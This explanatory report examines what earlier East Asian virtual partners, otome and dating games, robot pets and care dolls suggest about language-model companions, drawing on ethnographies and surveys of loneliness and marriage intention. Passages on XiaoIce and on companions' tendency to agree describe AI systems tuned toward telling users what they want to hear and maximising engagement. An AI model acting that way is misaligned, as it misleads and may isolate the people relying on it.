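# What earlier virtual partners and companion devices in East Asia reveal about the outcomes of AI companions

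## Virtual partners and companion devices before large language models

Virtual partners are fictional or software characters that people treat as a boyfriend, girlfriend or spouse. Companion devices are robots, dolls and tabletop machines made to keep someone company. Japanese companies have sold both since the 1990s, and Chinese and South Korean companies later began selling their own. For much of that time, researchers have studied whether these products make users feel less lonely, see less of other people or stop wanting to marry.

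The same questions now come up about language-model companions, which are chatbots for friendship, comfort or romance. They run on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to write one fitting word after another. Millions of people talk to these chatbots. They have existed for only a few years, so nobody knows how two decades of using one affects a person, but some people in Japan have kept a robot dog for longer than that. How useful their experience is as a guide to chatbots depends on how similar the old and new products are, and the old products differed widely from one another.

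### How the older products worked

The Tamagotchi, which the Japanese toymaker Bandai released in 1996, was the first of these devices to reach millions of people. According to DW's *Digital pet Tamagotchi turns 25* (2022), the owner set the clock and an egg hatched on the small screen. The toy then beeped at almost any hour when the pet needed food, play, a clean nappy or a nap, and the owner responded using three buttons. The pet died if neglected, and lived for 20 days at most even with good care. Although nobody could talk to it, parents in Germany looked after the eggs while their children were in class, and a German television presenter said publicly that the thought of hers dying was destroying her. Galbraith's *Bishōjo Games* draws on the work of the anthropologist Anne Allison, who attributed the attachment to the chores, because feeding and cleaning gave the pet its "life".

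Romance games, in which the player pursues a love story with a character, developed on Japanese home computers in the 1980s and early 1990s. In a dating simulation such as Konami's *Tokimeki Memorial* (1994), the player divides three years of high school between study, sport and dates. The program keeps a mostly hidden affection score for each girl, which rises or falls with the player's answers on dates. Many later games dropped most of this scoring and became closer to illustrated novels. The player reads text over a still drawing of a character and occasionally picks from a short list of replies, which decides the prewritten branch the story follows. Galbraith notes that some games offer fewer than ten such choices, with as much as half an hour between them. The player starts again to see another ending.

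Konami released *LovePlus* for the Nintendo DS handheld console in 2009. The game has no ending. Once the player has won over one of three schoolgirls, it switches to a "lover mode" that runs on the console's real-time clock. He earns points to ask his girlfriend out, sets a day and hour for the date, and has to switch the console on at that time. At unexpected moments she is in the mood for touch, and he strokes the screen with a stylus at the speed and pressure she likes. HuffPost put the combined sales of three versions at more than 600,000 copies. Galbraith is firm that the players he writes about did not mistake the game for reality. They enjoyed performing the relationship, often in front of each other, and would link two consoles so that their girlfriends could "talk" while the men talked too.

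Otome games, the branch for women, cast the player as a heroine with several men to court. The genre began in Japan with Koei's *Angelique* in 1994 and reached a wide audience through handheld consoles and then smartphones. The breakthrough in China was *Love and Producer*, a free phone game that Papergames released in December 2017. Its male characters text and call the player, but writers scripted every message, actors recorded the calls in advance, and she picks her replies from a menu. The company makes its money from random draws of cards that unlock new scenes. Its later game *Love and Deepspace* (2024) has three-dimensional male characters who follow a script as they keep the player company while she works or exercises.

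Sony's robot dog AIBO went on sale on 1 June 1999, and buyers in Japan took all 3,000 units within 20 minutes at 250,000 yen each, according to Web Japan's *Robotic Dog Expresses Joy, Sorrow* (1999). It learned by reward and punishment. If an owner showed it a red ball and hit it on the head, it would back away from the ball the next time; if the owner patted it instead, it would wag its tail and chase the ball. Its programmers gave it more than 50 kinds of behaviour modelled on dogs and cats, according to Web Japan's *Japan Atlas*. Sony's *AIBO Brochure* promised a personality that would grow with its owner until the robot became "your best friend". This was advertising, but the red ball example gives the claim some support. By 2005 the robot could say more than 1,000 English words, according to Sony (2005), but it could not hold even a scripted conversation.

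Sony sold 150,000 AIBOs before it discontinued the line in 2006 (Fortune, 2018). It released a new model in 2018, which Anthropology News describes as part of a wave of robots designed to show and evoke affection. Another is LOVOT, a furry robot on wheels that the Japanese start-up GROOVE X designed only to be loved. The old AIBO stored what it learned only in its body. The new AIBO and LOVOT also store it online, so a broken robot's data can be put into a new body. CASTAC's *The Future of LOVOT* describes a LOVOT fan who was delighted by the idea of a companion that never dies, and a former Sony employee who thought the robot in the new body would be a clone.

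Gatebox combined the device and the virtual partner. It is a glass cylinder in which a projector shows an animated young woman, Azuma Hikari, whom people call a hologram although the picture is flat. Morris (2016), in *The Creepy Virtual Assistant That Embodies Japan’s Biggest Problems*, reported that pre-orders began in December 2016 and that the product was marketed as half household helper and half pseudo-girlfriend. The first run was 300 units at 298,000 yen. Smith, in *We Can't Help But Feel a Little Weirded Out*, found the conversation feature weak. Owners had to press a button before speaking, and the company admitted that conversation was limited, though owners could also exchange text messages with Hikari when away from home. Digital Trends described a later mass-production model that could remember anniversaries. Gatebox's best-known owner is Akihiko Kondo, who held a wedding with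 the virtual singer Hatsune Miku in 2018.

Microsoft launched the chatbot XiaoIce in China in May 2014. Its engineers gave it the persona of an affectionate 18-year-old girl. Their paper, *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), explains how it chooses a reply. The software first rewrites the user's message so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. It labels the topic, mood and intention, and looks up the user's profile, which may include age, sex, job and interests. It then searches a store of earlier exchanges for up to 400 replies to similar messages, adds some candidates from a small neural network and from lectures and news articles, and picks the best. By 2018, 70% of its replies came from its own past conversations, so users mostly received sentences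 it had already sent to other people.

Zhou and colleagues reported 660 million XiaoIce users, counting subscribed accounts, while *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), published earlier the same year, gives "more than 100 million unique users". The engineers tuned the system to raise the number of turns per conversation, averaged over months, and reached 23. The longest session in China ran to 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours. These figures measure engagement and don't show whether the chatbot benefits its users. As an example of success, Zhou and colleagues describe a man who began by testing what XiaoIce could do, then moved on to comics and later to advice about girls. After nine weeks he turned to it first whenever he needed to talk, including on the day a woman rejected him. Someone worried about displacement, meaning time or feeling that would otherwise have gone to people, would read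 the same record as a warning. XiaoIce's makers chose this one user, so his case can't settle the question either way.

Hyodol, from South Korea, is a soft doll that looks like a small boy or girl and plays the part of a grandchild for old people, most of whom live alone. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the sensors in its head, hands, ears and body. It also reports that the doll asks daily about mood, pain, meals, medicine and sleep, and offers songs, quizzes, exercises and religious material. Users can also chat with it freely. Their answers to the daily questions go to relatives and to the local welfare centre, which can step in if something looks wrong. Old people were using the doll before the COVID-19 pandemic, and some of them knit it clothes and tuck it in at night.

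### What a language-model companion adds

The new companions differ from these products on five points, though from no single product on all five.

| Product | Open-ended talk | Memory | Adapts to the user | Tends to agree | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamagotchi (1996) | None | Its own age and health | Care changes how it grows | No, it needs things | Any, including unwelcome ones |
| Romance games (from the 1980s) | None, fixed script | Choices and scores | Picks a written branch | Depends on the player's answers | Any, until the story ends |
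| AIBO (1999) | None | Learned habits | Yes, in behaviour | No, it acts angry when hit | Any, while the battery lasts |
| *LovePlus* (2009) | None, fixed script | Dates and scores | Little | Affectionate, but with demands | Any, with appointments |
| XiaoIce (2014) | Yes, with gaps | A profile, little of past talk | Yes | Mostly | Any |
| Gatebox (2016) | Very limited | Anniversaries, in the later model | To the owner's daily rhythm | Yes | Any, mainly at home |
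| Chinese otome games (from 2017) | None, fixed script | Story progress | Little | Affectionate by script | Any |
| Hyodol (late 2010s) | Partly, in free chat | Health answers and use, for carers | In its care routines | Affectionate, but it nags about pills | Any, at home |
| Language-model companion | Yes | Often across months | Yes, in every reply | Strongly | Any |

Constant availability is the least new of the five. Liberati (2022), in *Digital Intimacy in China and Japan*, emphasizes that XiaoIce answers at once, when a human friend may be asleep or out of reach. But *LovePlus* owners could carry a virtual girlfriend with them years before XiaoIce was available. If constant availability by itself harms or helps people, the evidence on older products should show it.

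Among the older products, only XiaoIce offered fully open-ended conversation, though Hyodol had a more limited free chat. A language model composes a new answer to whatever the user types and can stay on a difficult subject for an evening. XiaoIce looked for a reply that fitted, and it changed the subject when it had too little information about a topic or the user's replies grew bland. It kept a profile of each user, but its working memory of the conversation was empty at the start of each session. The profile might record that a man was 25 and liked music, but XiaoIce would not have the details of last week's quarrel with his mother. Many language-model companions now save such details and use them in later conversations.

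The tendency to agree with users may be the largest difference between language-model companions and earlier products, and it is the one the earlier products reveal least about. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the models tend to give answers that users want to hear. XiaoIce had a similar tendency because it was designed to give empathetic, positive replies. But a Tamagotchi died if its owner neglected it, and a girl in a dating simulation could reject the player. In *LovePlus*, the player did much of the adapting because he had to learn how his virtual girlfriend liked to be touched. If people grew attached to these products because they had to look after them, a companion that requires almost nothing from its user might produce a different or weaker attachment.

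### Measuring what companions do

Loneliness is the painful feeling of having less contact or closeness than one wants. Social isolation is having little contact with other people, whether or not it hurts. For example, a talking doll might make an 80-year-old widow who lives alone feel less lonely in the evenings, so she stops going to the senior centre on Tuesdays and becomes more isolated. A neighbour who joins a choir might see thirty people a week but know none of them well and feel lonelier than before.

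Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Respondents rate 20 items, such as lacking companionship or feeling left out, from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Totals range from 20 to 80, with higher totals meaning more loneliness. Jung and colleagues describe the scale as a measure of social isolation too, but its items cover how people feel about their contacts rather than how many they have, so losing a weekly contact would barely change the total.

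Even a good scale does not show why a score changed. If a survey finds that players of romance games are less keen to marry than other people, the games may have put them off marriage, or people who had already given up on dating may have taken up the games. The second possibility is called selection, meaning that users differed from non-users before they began. It is very hard to tell the two apart using a survey taken at a single point in time.

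Researchers can get stronger evidence by following people over time alongside a control group of similar people who do not get the product. Ideally they assign people to the groups at random, so that the groups should differ at the start only by chance. A single-arm study has no control group and only compares people before and after. Jung and colleagues ran one with 278 Hyodol users, whose average loneliness score fell from 44.0 to 41.3 in about six months. The first survey took place in winter and early spring and the second between July and November, and the participants were also receiving home-care visits. The researchers acknowledge that the change of season or the visits could have affected the score. The study also included only people who agreed to remote mental healthcare, and they may not resemble other old people with a doll.

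Mediation analysis is a statistical test of whether one thing is linked to another through a third. A researcher might use it to test whether people who play more romance games want marriage less because the games already satisfy their wish for romance. If one questionnaire measures game play, satisfaction and desire for marriage at the same time, the test can show that the data fit this explanation. But the data may fit equally well if people play more romance games because they already want marriage less.

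Readers can ask three questions about any finding on the older products: whether its cause is something the new companions share, whether researchers have seen the same effect with language-model companions, and whether they have seen it outside East Asia. If Hyodol improves an old woman's mood by getting her to eat and take her pills on time, a chatbot that only talks will not do the same, but if the conversation improves her mood, a language model might do it better. A shared cause is a good reason to study whether language-model companions have the same effect, but it cannot replace those studies. Attachment to Tamagotchis is not limited to East Asia, since Germans grieved for theirs too. It is less certain that old people elsewhere would respond to a robot grandchild in the same way, and Jung and colleagues suspect that the response depends on what family and caring for the young mean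 where they live.

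## Fieldwork with people who live with virtual partners and robot pets

Some researchers have studied small groups of users by going to the places where players meet, visiting owners, interviewing both at length and reading what they write to each other online. *Love for a handsome man requires a lot of friends* (Giard, 2024) draws on four years with about a dozen players of otome games in Japan and on fifty interviews, some of them with people who write and sell the games.

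Fieldwork like this can show how a virtual boyfriend fits into a woman's week, whom she tells about him and what she thinks he does for her. It can't show how common women like her are, because the researchers didn't choose players at random. It also can't show what she would have done without the game. A player who has no human boyfriend and ten friends from the game might have stayed single anyway, and might have made as many friends through another hobby.

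### Men who play romance games

The *LovePlus* players whom Galbraith describes often played in public, although people in Japan and abroad have long imagined the male player as a man who hides from others and confuses his game with reality. These players took the console out on dates, sprayed it with women's perfume and bought presents for the girl in the game. Some travelled to resort towns and insisted on a more expensive booking for two. At least one held a wedding and kissed the console. Part of this was a joke for friends or an audience, but Galbraith thinks the joke also strengthened the attachment, because other people had seen the couple together. He doesn't count how many players behaved like this, and a man who never took his console out of the house would have been harder to notice.

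According to Liberati, the game's virtual girlfriend could ask the player to go out to a restaurant, a cinema or an ice-cream shop. The game also had an emergency option for players thinking of suicide, in which she told them how much she cared and promised always to be there. Liberati describes what the designers intended but gives no evidence that this helped anyone.

Researchers disagree about what men want from these games. Emily Taylor, whose work Galbraith discusses, argued that the games offer relationships with women who have no needs or expectations, so the player stays in control. Galbraith accepts that this may be part of the appeal. But he points out that players buy a whole genre of "crying games" in order to weep over a girl's troubles, and that a *LovePlus* player has to respond when his girlfriend wants attention. If Taylor is right, a language-model companion that agrees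 with everything should suit these men even better than the games did, whereas on Galbraith's account some of them would find it dull.

Players have mixed views on whether the games prepare them for human partners. Yasushi Harada, a player who spoke to VICE, said that men can learn from the games by making harmless mistakes. He also thought that a man who dealt with women only in games might misunderstand how to treat a real woman gently. Both could easily be true of different men, and interviews can't show which is more common.

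### Women who love the same character

Each woman in Giard's study loves a character whom thousands of other women also love, a problem that a man with a private girlfriend on a console can mostly ignore. Some of the women refuse to share and say so on their Twitter profiles. They block rivals and stay away from fan events to avoid seeing another woman wearing his badge. But Chika, a 29-year-old player in Tokyo, told Giard that most players welcome other women who love the same character and treat it as a reason to become friends. Many also believe that each woman has her own version of him. Chika compared this to friends who go to a pet shop together to buy poodles and each go home with a different dog.

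In June 2017, twenty women each paid 7,000 yen to marry the same character, Kento Fuwa, in a rented chapel in Tokyo. They ate cake together for an hour, then took turns standing beside a life-size cut-out of him for less than a minute each while another bride took photographs. A 23-year-old who was there told Giard she hadn't felt jealous. Women could also pay 100,000 yen for a separate ceremony alone with him, and she suspected that those who did were unwilling to share him.

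Companies have commercial reasons to bring these women together. In the phone game *Wolf Toxic*, a player can have up to fifty friends who send her energy points every day, and she would struggle to reach the most romantic endings without them. Companies also sell badges and figures in sealed packets. A fan who wants her favourite either keeps buying or finds a stranger to swap with, and many swap in a small park in Ikebukuro, the Tokyo district where female fans shop. At the largest fair for otome games, which draws up to 100,000 visitors, a quarter of the floor is set aside for swapping. A marketing manager at Cybird, one of the big otome companies, told Giard that finding someone to trade with is part of the fun.

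Giard concludes that the games help women make friends and resist the pressure to marry. This is plausible for the women she met, but the women who refuse to share avoid the events where a researcher would meet them. She also counts very small interactions as contact, such as a nod between strangers who recognise each other's badges. A nod may briefly make someone feel less lonely, but it does little to reduce her social isolation. The friendships also depend on the product. A chatbot that talks to each user in private, with no list of friends and nothing to swap, gives her much less reason to meet anyone.

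Some of what players value is private. An anthropologist who writes for CASTAC met a marketing professional in Shanghai, in her mid-twenties, who spends about two hours a day in a romance game and says she has to chat with her character every night before bed. The anthropologist thinks the makers of these games design them to make players feel listened to. Most otome games are scripted, though, while a language model would at least respond to what she typed about her day, so the nightly chat she values most is also the part of the game that a chatbot could most easily replace.

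### Akihiko Kondo and other people who marry characters

Kondo is probably the best-known person with a virtual partner. Aoki and Kimura (2021), in *Sexuality and Affection in the Time of Technological Innovation*, pieced together his life from his blog, social media and other online material. He had been falling in love with characters from comics and animation since junior high school. Later he worked as a school administrator, and two women on the staff bullied him. He couldn't sleep, lost his appetite and thought about killing himself. An online friend and a counsellor persuaded him to take a year's leave. Around that time he became a fan of Hatsune Miku, a singing-voice program represented by a cartoon girl with turquoise hair. In 2008 one of her songs made him cry, and he couldn't stop. He played it again and again, and came to feel that she had healed him.

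He married her on 4 November 2018, in a ceremony that cost 2 million yen. He chose to have 39 guests because the Japanese for three and nine can sound like "mi" and "ku". One guest was a member of the upper house of parliament. He had invited his family and co-workers, but they all refused, so the guests were largely strangers and online friends, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished in 2022. Aoki and Kimura write that his mother later sent him money as a wedding present, and that he wondered whether this meant she understood.

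In *Japan*, a report for the broadcaster DW, Ryall (2023) quotes Kondo as saying that younger colleagues were more understanding than older ones and that many of the school's pupils celebrated with him. A senior colleague told him to stop talking to the press because it was "annoying". He refused, and the atmosphere at work got worse. Strangers called him crazy, and some sent death threats.

Kondo recovered while he was away from the bullies and had a counsellor, so nobody can tell how much of the recovery was due to Miku, and his case can't prove that virtual partners save lonely people. It also can't prove that they take people away from human partners. By his own account, he had decided long before he met Miku that he would never love a real person, partly because a series of crushes had rejected him and partly because he didn't want the life that Japanese society expected of him. If he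 is right, Miku did little to keep him from a human partner, but he gave this account years later, as a campaigner for people like himself.

Fame also changed his life. An invitation to speak at a Kyoto University symposium in 2019 gave him the idea of returning to study, and he later went to law school to learn about minority rights. Hundreds of people wrote to him for advice. A man who keeps a Miku doll privately in his flat gets neither these opportunities and letters nor the death threats.

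Kondo lived with a hologram of Miku as his partner until 2020, when Gatebox withdrew it. He told an interviewer that the hologram had no mind of its own because it could give only a limited set of programmed replies, but he hoped that future technology might give it a mind. A language model would remove the limit on replies, and someone who had waited years for this might no longer distinguish as clearly between giving a reply and having a mind.

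Not everyone who marries a character resembles him. Yasuaki Watanabe, who also appears in the NZ Herald report, had divorced a woman several years before he married a character from an animated series. He found the new relationship easier because nobody made demands on his time, although he missed being touched. He now runs a small business that registers such marriages, and issued about 100 certificates in a year. Kina Horikawa, a 23-year-old call-centre worker, left her human boyfriend because he grew jealous of her character. She goes on double dates with friends who have characters of their own. Hers is the clearest case of displacement among these stories because she gave up a human relationship, but she still sees plenty of people.

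More people received marriage certificates than held weddings. In 2017 Gatebox's makers issued unofficial certificates to people who wanted to marry a character, and 3,708 people took part. Aoki and Kimura describe them all as Miku fans. This seems to be a mistake, because one of Giard's interviewees was among them and had married a male character from *King of Prism*. All 3,708 filled in a form, but some were surely having a bit of fun, while others meant it as much as Kondo did.

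Yuu Matsuura has interviewed people who call themselves fictosexual, meaning that they feel love or desire for fictional characters. Matsuura doubts that a character is a substitute for a person at all, and in a column draws a comparison with the mock meat that Taiwanese Buddhists eat. People probably first ate it because they wanted meat, but as the cooking develops and mock meat gains enthusiasts of its own, some of them may come to want it for itself. In the same way, a person might love a drawn character because it is a drawn character, and have no interest in a human who resembles it.

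According to a Wikipedia article summarising the interviews, fictosexual people face much the same pressure as asexual people, because others assume that everyone must want sex with another person. The article also mentions interviews in Taiwan, so the identity isn't confined to Japan. If Matsuura is right, some respondents to a survey on whether virtual partners reduce the wish to marry never had that wish. But the interviewees already use a special word for their desire, and most players of romance games don't. For someone who would like a girlfriend and hasn't found one, the game may well be a substitute.

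### When virtual romance leads to a human being

Some otome players in China hire someone to play a character from their game for a day. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Creation of Intimacy*, interviewed 15 people about this, nearly all of them women between 18 and 22. Some had paid for a date, some had dressed up as the character, and several had done both. Before they meet, customer and performer often exchange a short questionnaire about looks, nicknames, relationship status and how much closeness each is comfortable with. The customer usually decides where they spend the day. One 18-year-old said she began by calling her performer "teacher" and ended up using the kind of pet names couples use.

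A 22-year-old customer said she had begun to want to hug her character and hold his hand, which she couldn't do through a phone. She also wanted to find out whether she could love and communicate. The game seems to have increased her wish for contact with a person. Another interviewee still remembered the performer's encouragement and their promise to meet again, and said this gave her the strength to keep going.

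Almost all the customers described "withdrawal symptoms" the day after, a mixture of sadness, confusion and trouble returning to ordinary life. Often they couldn't tell whether they missed the character, the performer or something they had imagined. Performers had problems too. One customer worked out from a photograph where a performer was celebrating her birthday, turned up uninvited and demanded a lift home.

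These dates are evidence against the simplest version of the displacement worry, that a virtual partner leaves a person with no desire for human company. But the customer pays for the date, it lasts a day, and the other person is playing a character somebody else wrote. Zhou, Xu and colleagues didn't track whether any customers later formed unpaid relationships. They also found their interviewees by asking each one to suggest others, so they heard only from people already involved, and most otome players may never have considered hiring anyone.

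In the Japanese part of VRChat, an online world where people meet as animated figures called avatars, the partner is human from the beginning. Bredikhina (2022), in *Virtual “sweet relationships” in Japan*, analysed 26 blog posts by 24 writers and interviewed 11 of them about being in couples there. They call what they do "sugar", and when a relationship ends, they say it has turned to salt. A sugar couple typically meets through friends or at an event, and one of them later confesses their feelings. Some announce the relationship on Twitter with photographs of matching rings. They watch videos together, visit virtual landscapes and sometimes wear their headsets to bed to fall asleep side by side while in different homes. Some hold a wedding in a virtual church.

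Most of these couples are two men who both appear as cute girls, and most of the men describe themselves as heterosexual. They told Bredikhina that they were tired from work and wanted comfort, and that nobody in VRChat judged them by salary or looks. But they did judge each other by cuteness, and some wondered whether they would have loved their partner if he had used a different avatar. Some partners became friends who met offline, while others kept the relationship inside VRChat. One man had a wife he loved and several people he cherished in the virtual world.

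Bredikhina and a colleague had earlier surveyed 1,069 Japanese users of such worlds, and 29% said they had been in a romantic relationship with someone they met there. People who answer such surveys are probably keener than the average user, but the result suggests that her bloggers weren't isolated cases. *Intimate Fantasies*, an ethnography of online gamers in Japan, describes something similar, but without weddings. The players kept the fantasy world apart from their offline identities and used it to look for genuine human connections.

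VRChat mostly shows that people who enjoy a cartoon avatar may still want a person behind it. That person can be busy, get bored or leave. Kondo's Miku couldn't do any of these of her own accord, and neither can a chatbot, though its company can withdraw it. The Chinese dates are a better comparison for language-model companions, because those players began with software and then looked for a human. They largely wanted touch, which a better conversation on the phone wouldn't have given them.

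### Owners of robots and dolls

*Haptic Creatures* (Katsuno and White, 2022) reports on people meeting a robot for the first time. In 2019 Katsuno showed 20 participants at his university a Qoobo, a headless, furry cushion with a tail that wags when someone strokes it. Three took one home, and the paper describes the experiences of two, both 21-year-old women.

Hikari had grown up with a cat but couldn't keep one in her flat. At first the robot reminded her so strongly of the cat that she tossed it from side to side, as she used to do with the cat. After a few days she noticed that the robot never got warm and never came to her. She also found it too obedient, since a cat will rebel. From then on she thought of it as a machine, although she could still be surprised by a memory when its tail brushed her arm.

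Kaori, who had allergies and had never owned a cat, kept her Qoobo for about three months. When she lost a video game, she would stroke it, and the tail's response made her feel better. She had tried talking to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, when she was lonely, but words have fairly clear meanings, so she could tell when an answer was wrong, which reminded her that Siri was a program. She never had this problem when stroking the robot.

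Kaori was comparing a cushion with the Siri of 2019. Language models give far fewer answers that miss the point, so they might avoid the disappointment she described. Hikari's complaint about obedience is harder to fix with better language, because models that tend to agree with their users have more of the quality she disliked. Two students' comments can only suggest what to test. Katsuno and White also report that people in the robot industry speak of a "three-month barrier", the point by which owners tend to lose interest. Researchers who end a study after a few weeks could mistake excitement about a new device for a lasting effect.

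Some owners stay interested for much longer, and contact with other owners seems to be part of the reason. Aoki and Kimura studied people who own a Robohon, a small robot-shaped phone that talks, sings, dances and recognises its owner's face. A Facebook group for owners had 656 members in early 2020. Members posted pictures of their robots at restaurants and at New Year, and many owners made robot clothes and accessories and sold them to each other. The company ran group trips for the robots without their owners, and sent the owners photographs of their Robohon at the sights. AIBO owners have also grieved together at memorial services for robots that nobody could repair.

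Owners dress LOVOTs too, and White photographed one in a onesie and another in overalls. GROOVE X says that looking after a LOVOT develops a person's power to love, which would be the opposite of displacement. White (2023) reports this as the company's claim, and neither he nor the company supports it by comparing owners with other people.

Aoki and Kimura received 39 replies to a questionnaire they posted in the Robohon group. Twenty-five were from women, and the largest age group was people in their fifties. Of the 37 who said what the robot meant to them, 14 called it family, eight a partner and five a friend. Only three called it a robot or a tool. Fifteen of the 39 said it was alive or had a heart, though four of them said it was alive from their own point of view. Eleven said it had no heart or soul, but one of them added that if it broke, they would still feel as though it had been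 alive. The answers came from about 6% of a group for enthusiasts, and people who had stopped using their Robohon were unlikely to be in the group.

The same researchers reached only 12 owners of love dolls, which are life-size dolls made for sex. Two of the 12 said they had bought a doll for that purpose, while five wanted a model for photographs or wigs. Seven said they didn't have sex with their dolls, and seven believed that the dolls had a heart or soul. These 12 may not be typical, because owners with less embarrassing answers may have been more willing to respond.

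The researchers also visited Senji Nakajima, a married man in his sixties who bought his first doll when his employer moved him to another city, away from his family. He was lonely and disliked going out by himself. He told them that the doll healed him, and he liked that it didn't talk. By the time of the visit he was organising outings for owners and their dolls and inviting owners to his home to chat. He ended up with a circle of friends, but he had to find the other owners and arrange the meetings himself.

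### Robots in care homes

Private owners choose their robots and can put them away, but in a care home managers buy the robot and staff have to make it work. Japanese care homes use talking robots for sing-alongs, quizzes and exercise classes, partly because the country is short of carers. One of the best known is Pepper, a white humanoid about 120 centimetres tall with large eyes and a childlike voice, which SoftBank introduced in 2014 and advertised as able to read emotions.

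White summarises James Wright's study of the robot Pepper in a Japanese care home. Pepper couldn't run by itself, so staff had to help it. Wright concluded that robots like this were displacing some of the carers' skills and direct contact with residents, rather than replacing the carers themselves, because carers who spent time on the robot had less time for residents.

This displacement happens because somebody else has rearranged the day so that the carer is looking at the machine, not because the resident has turned away from people, as is feared with virtual girlfriends. A resident might enjoy the quiz and still have fewer conversations with the staff, and a questionnaire about her mood during the quiz would miss this. A chatbot on a tablet should need less help than a robot with wheels and arms, so the extra work may shrink. But a home could treat the chatbot as a reason to employ fewer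 people, and then residents would lose human contact even if the chatbot worked perfectly.

### Who meets contempt, and how they deal with it

Japanese has a pair of words for the divide between these users and everyone else. An *otaku* is a devoted fan of animation, comics and games, and a *riajuu* is someone whose real life is full, usually with friends and a partner. Liberati describes otaku as people who build their relationships only through digital technology and don't talk to other human beings, but this stereotype fits poorly with men who link their consoles to chat, or women who swap badges with strangers in a park. The makers of *LovePlus* said the game would feel so much like a real relationship that it would turn its players into riajuu.

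Contempt for male fans has a strong element of fear. In the 1990s Japan had a public panic about otaku, which Galbraith links partly to the idea that they had failed as men. They liked stories about young girls, spent their money on them and didn't seem to be starting families. His later book, *The Ethics of Affect*, is about men who play sexually explicit games, whom people in Japan and overseas tend to see as deviant and dangerous. Some of these games depict rape and incest, so part of the hostility is about their content and would exist even if nobody loved the characters. Most romance games are much tamer, but their players share the reputation. In an article about its own research on romance games, Hiroshima University says that people have often viewed the fans as bizarre or perverse and feared that they would replace real relationships with digital ones.

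Women are usually accused of selfishness. A member of Japan's governing party told a rally in 2018 that single women would end up in nursing homes at the expense of other people's children. He meant all single women, but Giard believes the blame falls more heavily on those who also spend their evenings with a fictional man. The players she studied have heard people like themselves described as a burden on the nation.

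Critics of the games for men and the games for women are largely angry that young adults aren't marrying and having children. Old people with robots seem to escape most of the ridicule, perhaps because nobody expects them to have children. Official approval may also help, since in South Korea the local government often supplies Hyodol robots as a kind of care. This explanation is a guess from separate studies, because none of these researchers asked the public to compare a young man, a young woman and an old widow. Old people may also feel ashamed of needing a doll for company and not tell an interviewer.

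Whether a companion is associated with sex also makes a difference. Aoki and Kimura wrote to people who run blogs and social media pages about love dolls and got no replies. They reached their 12 owners only after a woman whose company holds memorial services for dolls shared the questionnaire. For Robohon, they asked the administrator of the Facebook group and got 39 answers. Yet Nakajima said that strangers who saw him out with his dolls were mostly curious, and some asked for a photo with the dolls. The worst treatment in these accounts came from people who were either very close or anonymous. Kondo's relatives stayed away from his wedding, and people he had never met sent him death threats. Kaori's mother reacted more mildly, calling the headless cushion creepy when she saw it over Skype.

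Many users hide their attachment to virtual characters in public. Fans carry "painful bags", which have a clear window full of badges of one character, but many keep the window covered on public transport until they get near Ikebukuro. Until about 2017, women who played otome games on trains also bought filters that made the screen look blank from the side. The filters have since gone out of use, and a public relations officer at Cybird told Giard that women are more open than they were. The company has an interest in saying so, but the sociologist Izumi Tsuji similarly told Ryall that many young people now see nothing odd in loving a character, though older people are less understanding.

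Some of Giard's players answer back by joking about their "sinful engagement" to a character or making fun of the riajuu for being so pleased with reality. Kondo founded an association for fictosexual people in 2023, and it had four members when Ryall wrote about it. Hundreds of people had contacted Kondo privately, so many more seem willing to confide in someone than to join a named group. Part of the reason may be that people who expect to be dismissed have little to gain from speaking in public. *"Foreclosure/Erasure" of Claims-Making by the Everyday Life as Taken for Granted* (Matsuura, 2022) examines how ordinary assumptions about sexuality shut out what fictosexual people say before anyone has considered it.

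The stigma exists outside Japan too. Karhulahti and Välisalo (2021), in *Fictosexuality, Fictoromance, and Fictophilia*, analysed 71 English-language discussions (1,667 messages) about love for fictional characters, posted on 28 forums between 2009 and 2018. Many of the writers asked whether they were normal. They feared that people they knew would laugh at them or think them mentally ill, and several said they had nobody to talk to offline. Replies from people with similar feelings often comforted them. Writers on general, mental-health and fan forums often discussed such love as a problem, though those on fan forums also repeatedly called it common and normal.

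Nearly all of the writers knew that their characters didn't exist, and for many of them this was what hurt. One wrote that a character from a story game was "all fake and scripted" and in the same message begged for her to become real. Karhulahti and Välisalo call this a paradox, but the experience is familiar. People cry at films without believing in them, and these writers had similar feelings that lasted for years. Galbraith's players and Kondo also distinguished between a real feeling and an unreal partner, which makes this one of the most consistent findings in this fieldwork.

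Forum posters also described opposite experiences with human partners. One woman found her boyfriend of a year and a half less exciting than the characters she looked up online. Another poster, who had recently been through a break-up, said that a crush on a character brightened the day and was a good reminder of what to look for in the next partner. Some described their attachment as a phase that they had learned from and left behind. The researchers couldn't check anyone's age or country. The posters are also probably more distressed than the average fan, because people who are content with a fictional love have less reason to ask strangers whether they are normal. Similarly, fans at the Tokyo events probably experience more friendship than the average fan.

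## Surveys and population figures on virtual romance and marriage

Kina Horikawa left her boyfriend because of a character, while Akihiko Kondo had given up on human partners long before falling in love with Hatsune Miku. Blaming virtual partners for falling marriage rates assumes that cases like Horikawa's are the more common kind. Fieldwork covers too few people to test this, so researchers need surveys of users and national marriage counts. But the surveys leave out people without a virtual partner, and the marriage counts don't record who has one.

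### A survey of 503 people with virtual partners

Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2025) surveyed Chinese users for *Romantic Relationships with Virtual Agents and People's Marriage Intention in Real Life*. According to Dolan's *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* (2025), the online survey ran from December 2023 to February 2024 and included 321 women and 182 men, all of whom had been in a romantic relationship with a virtual character in the past year. They used snowball sampling, starting with players of romance games such as *Light and Night*, *VR Kanojo* and *Mr. Love: Queen's Choice* (the English title of *Love and Producer*), who then brought in people they knew. Many of the participants therefore probably loved characters who follow a script, although Dolan's headline refers to "AI lovers".

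The participants reported how much time they spent with the character, how close they felt, how real the relationship seemed and whether they wished they could have it in real life. They also rated their enjoyment, their immersion and how competent they felt in the relationship. Other questions covered their attitude to marriage, the social norms they saw around it and how much control they felt over marrying. The final questions measured marriage intention, which is how strongly a person says they intend to marry a human partner.

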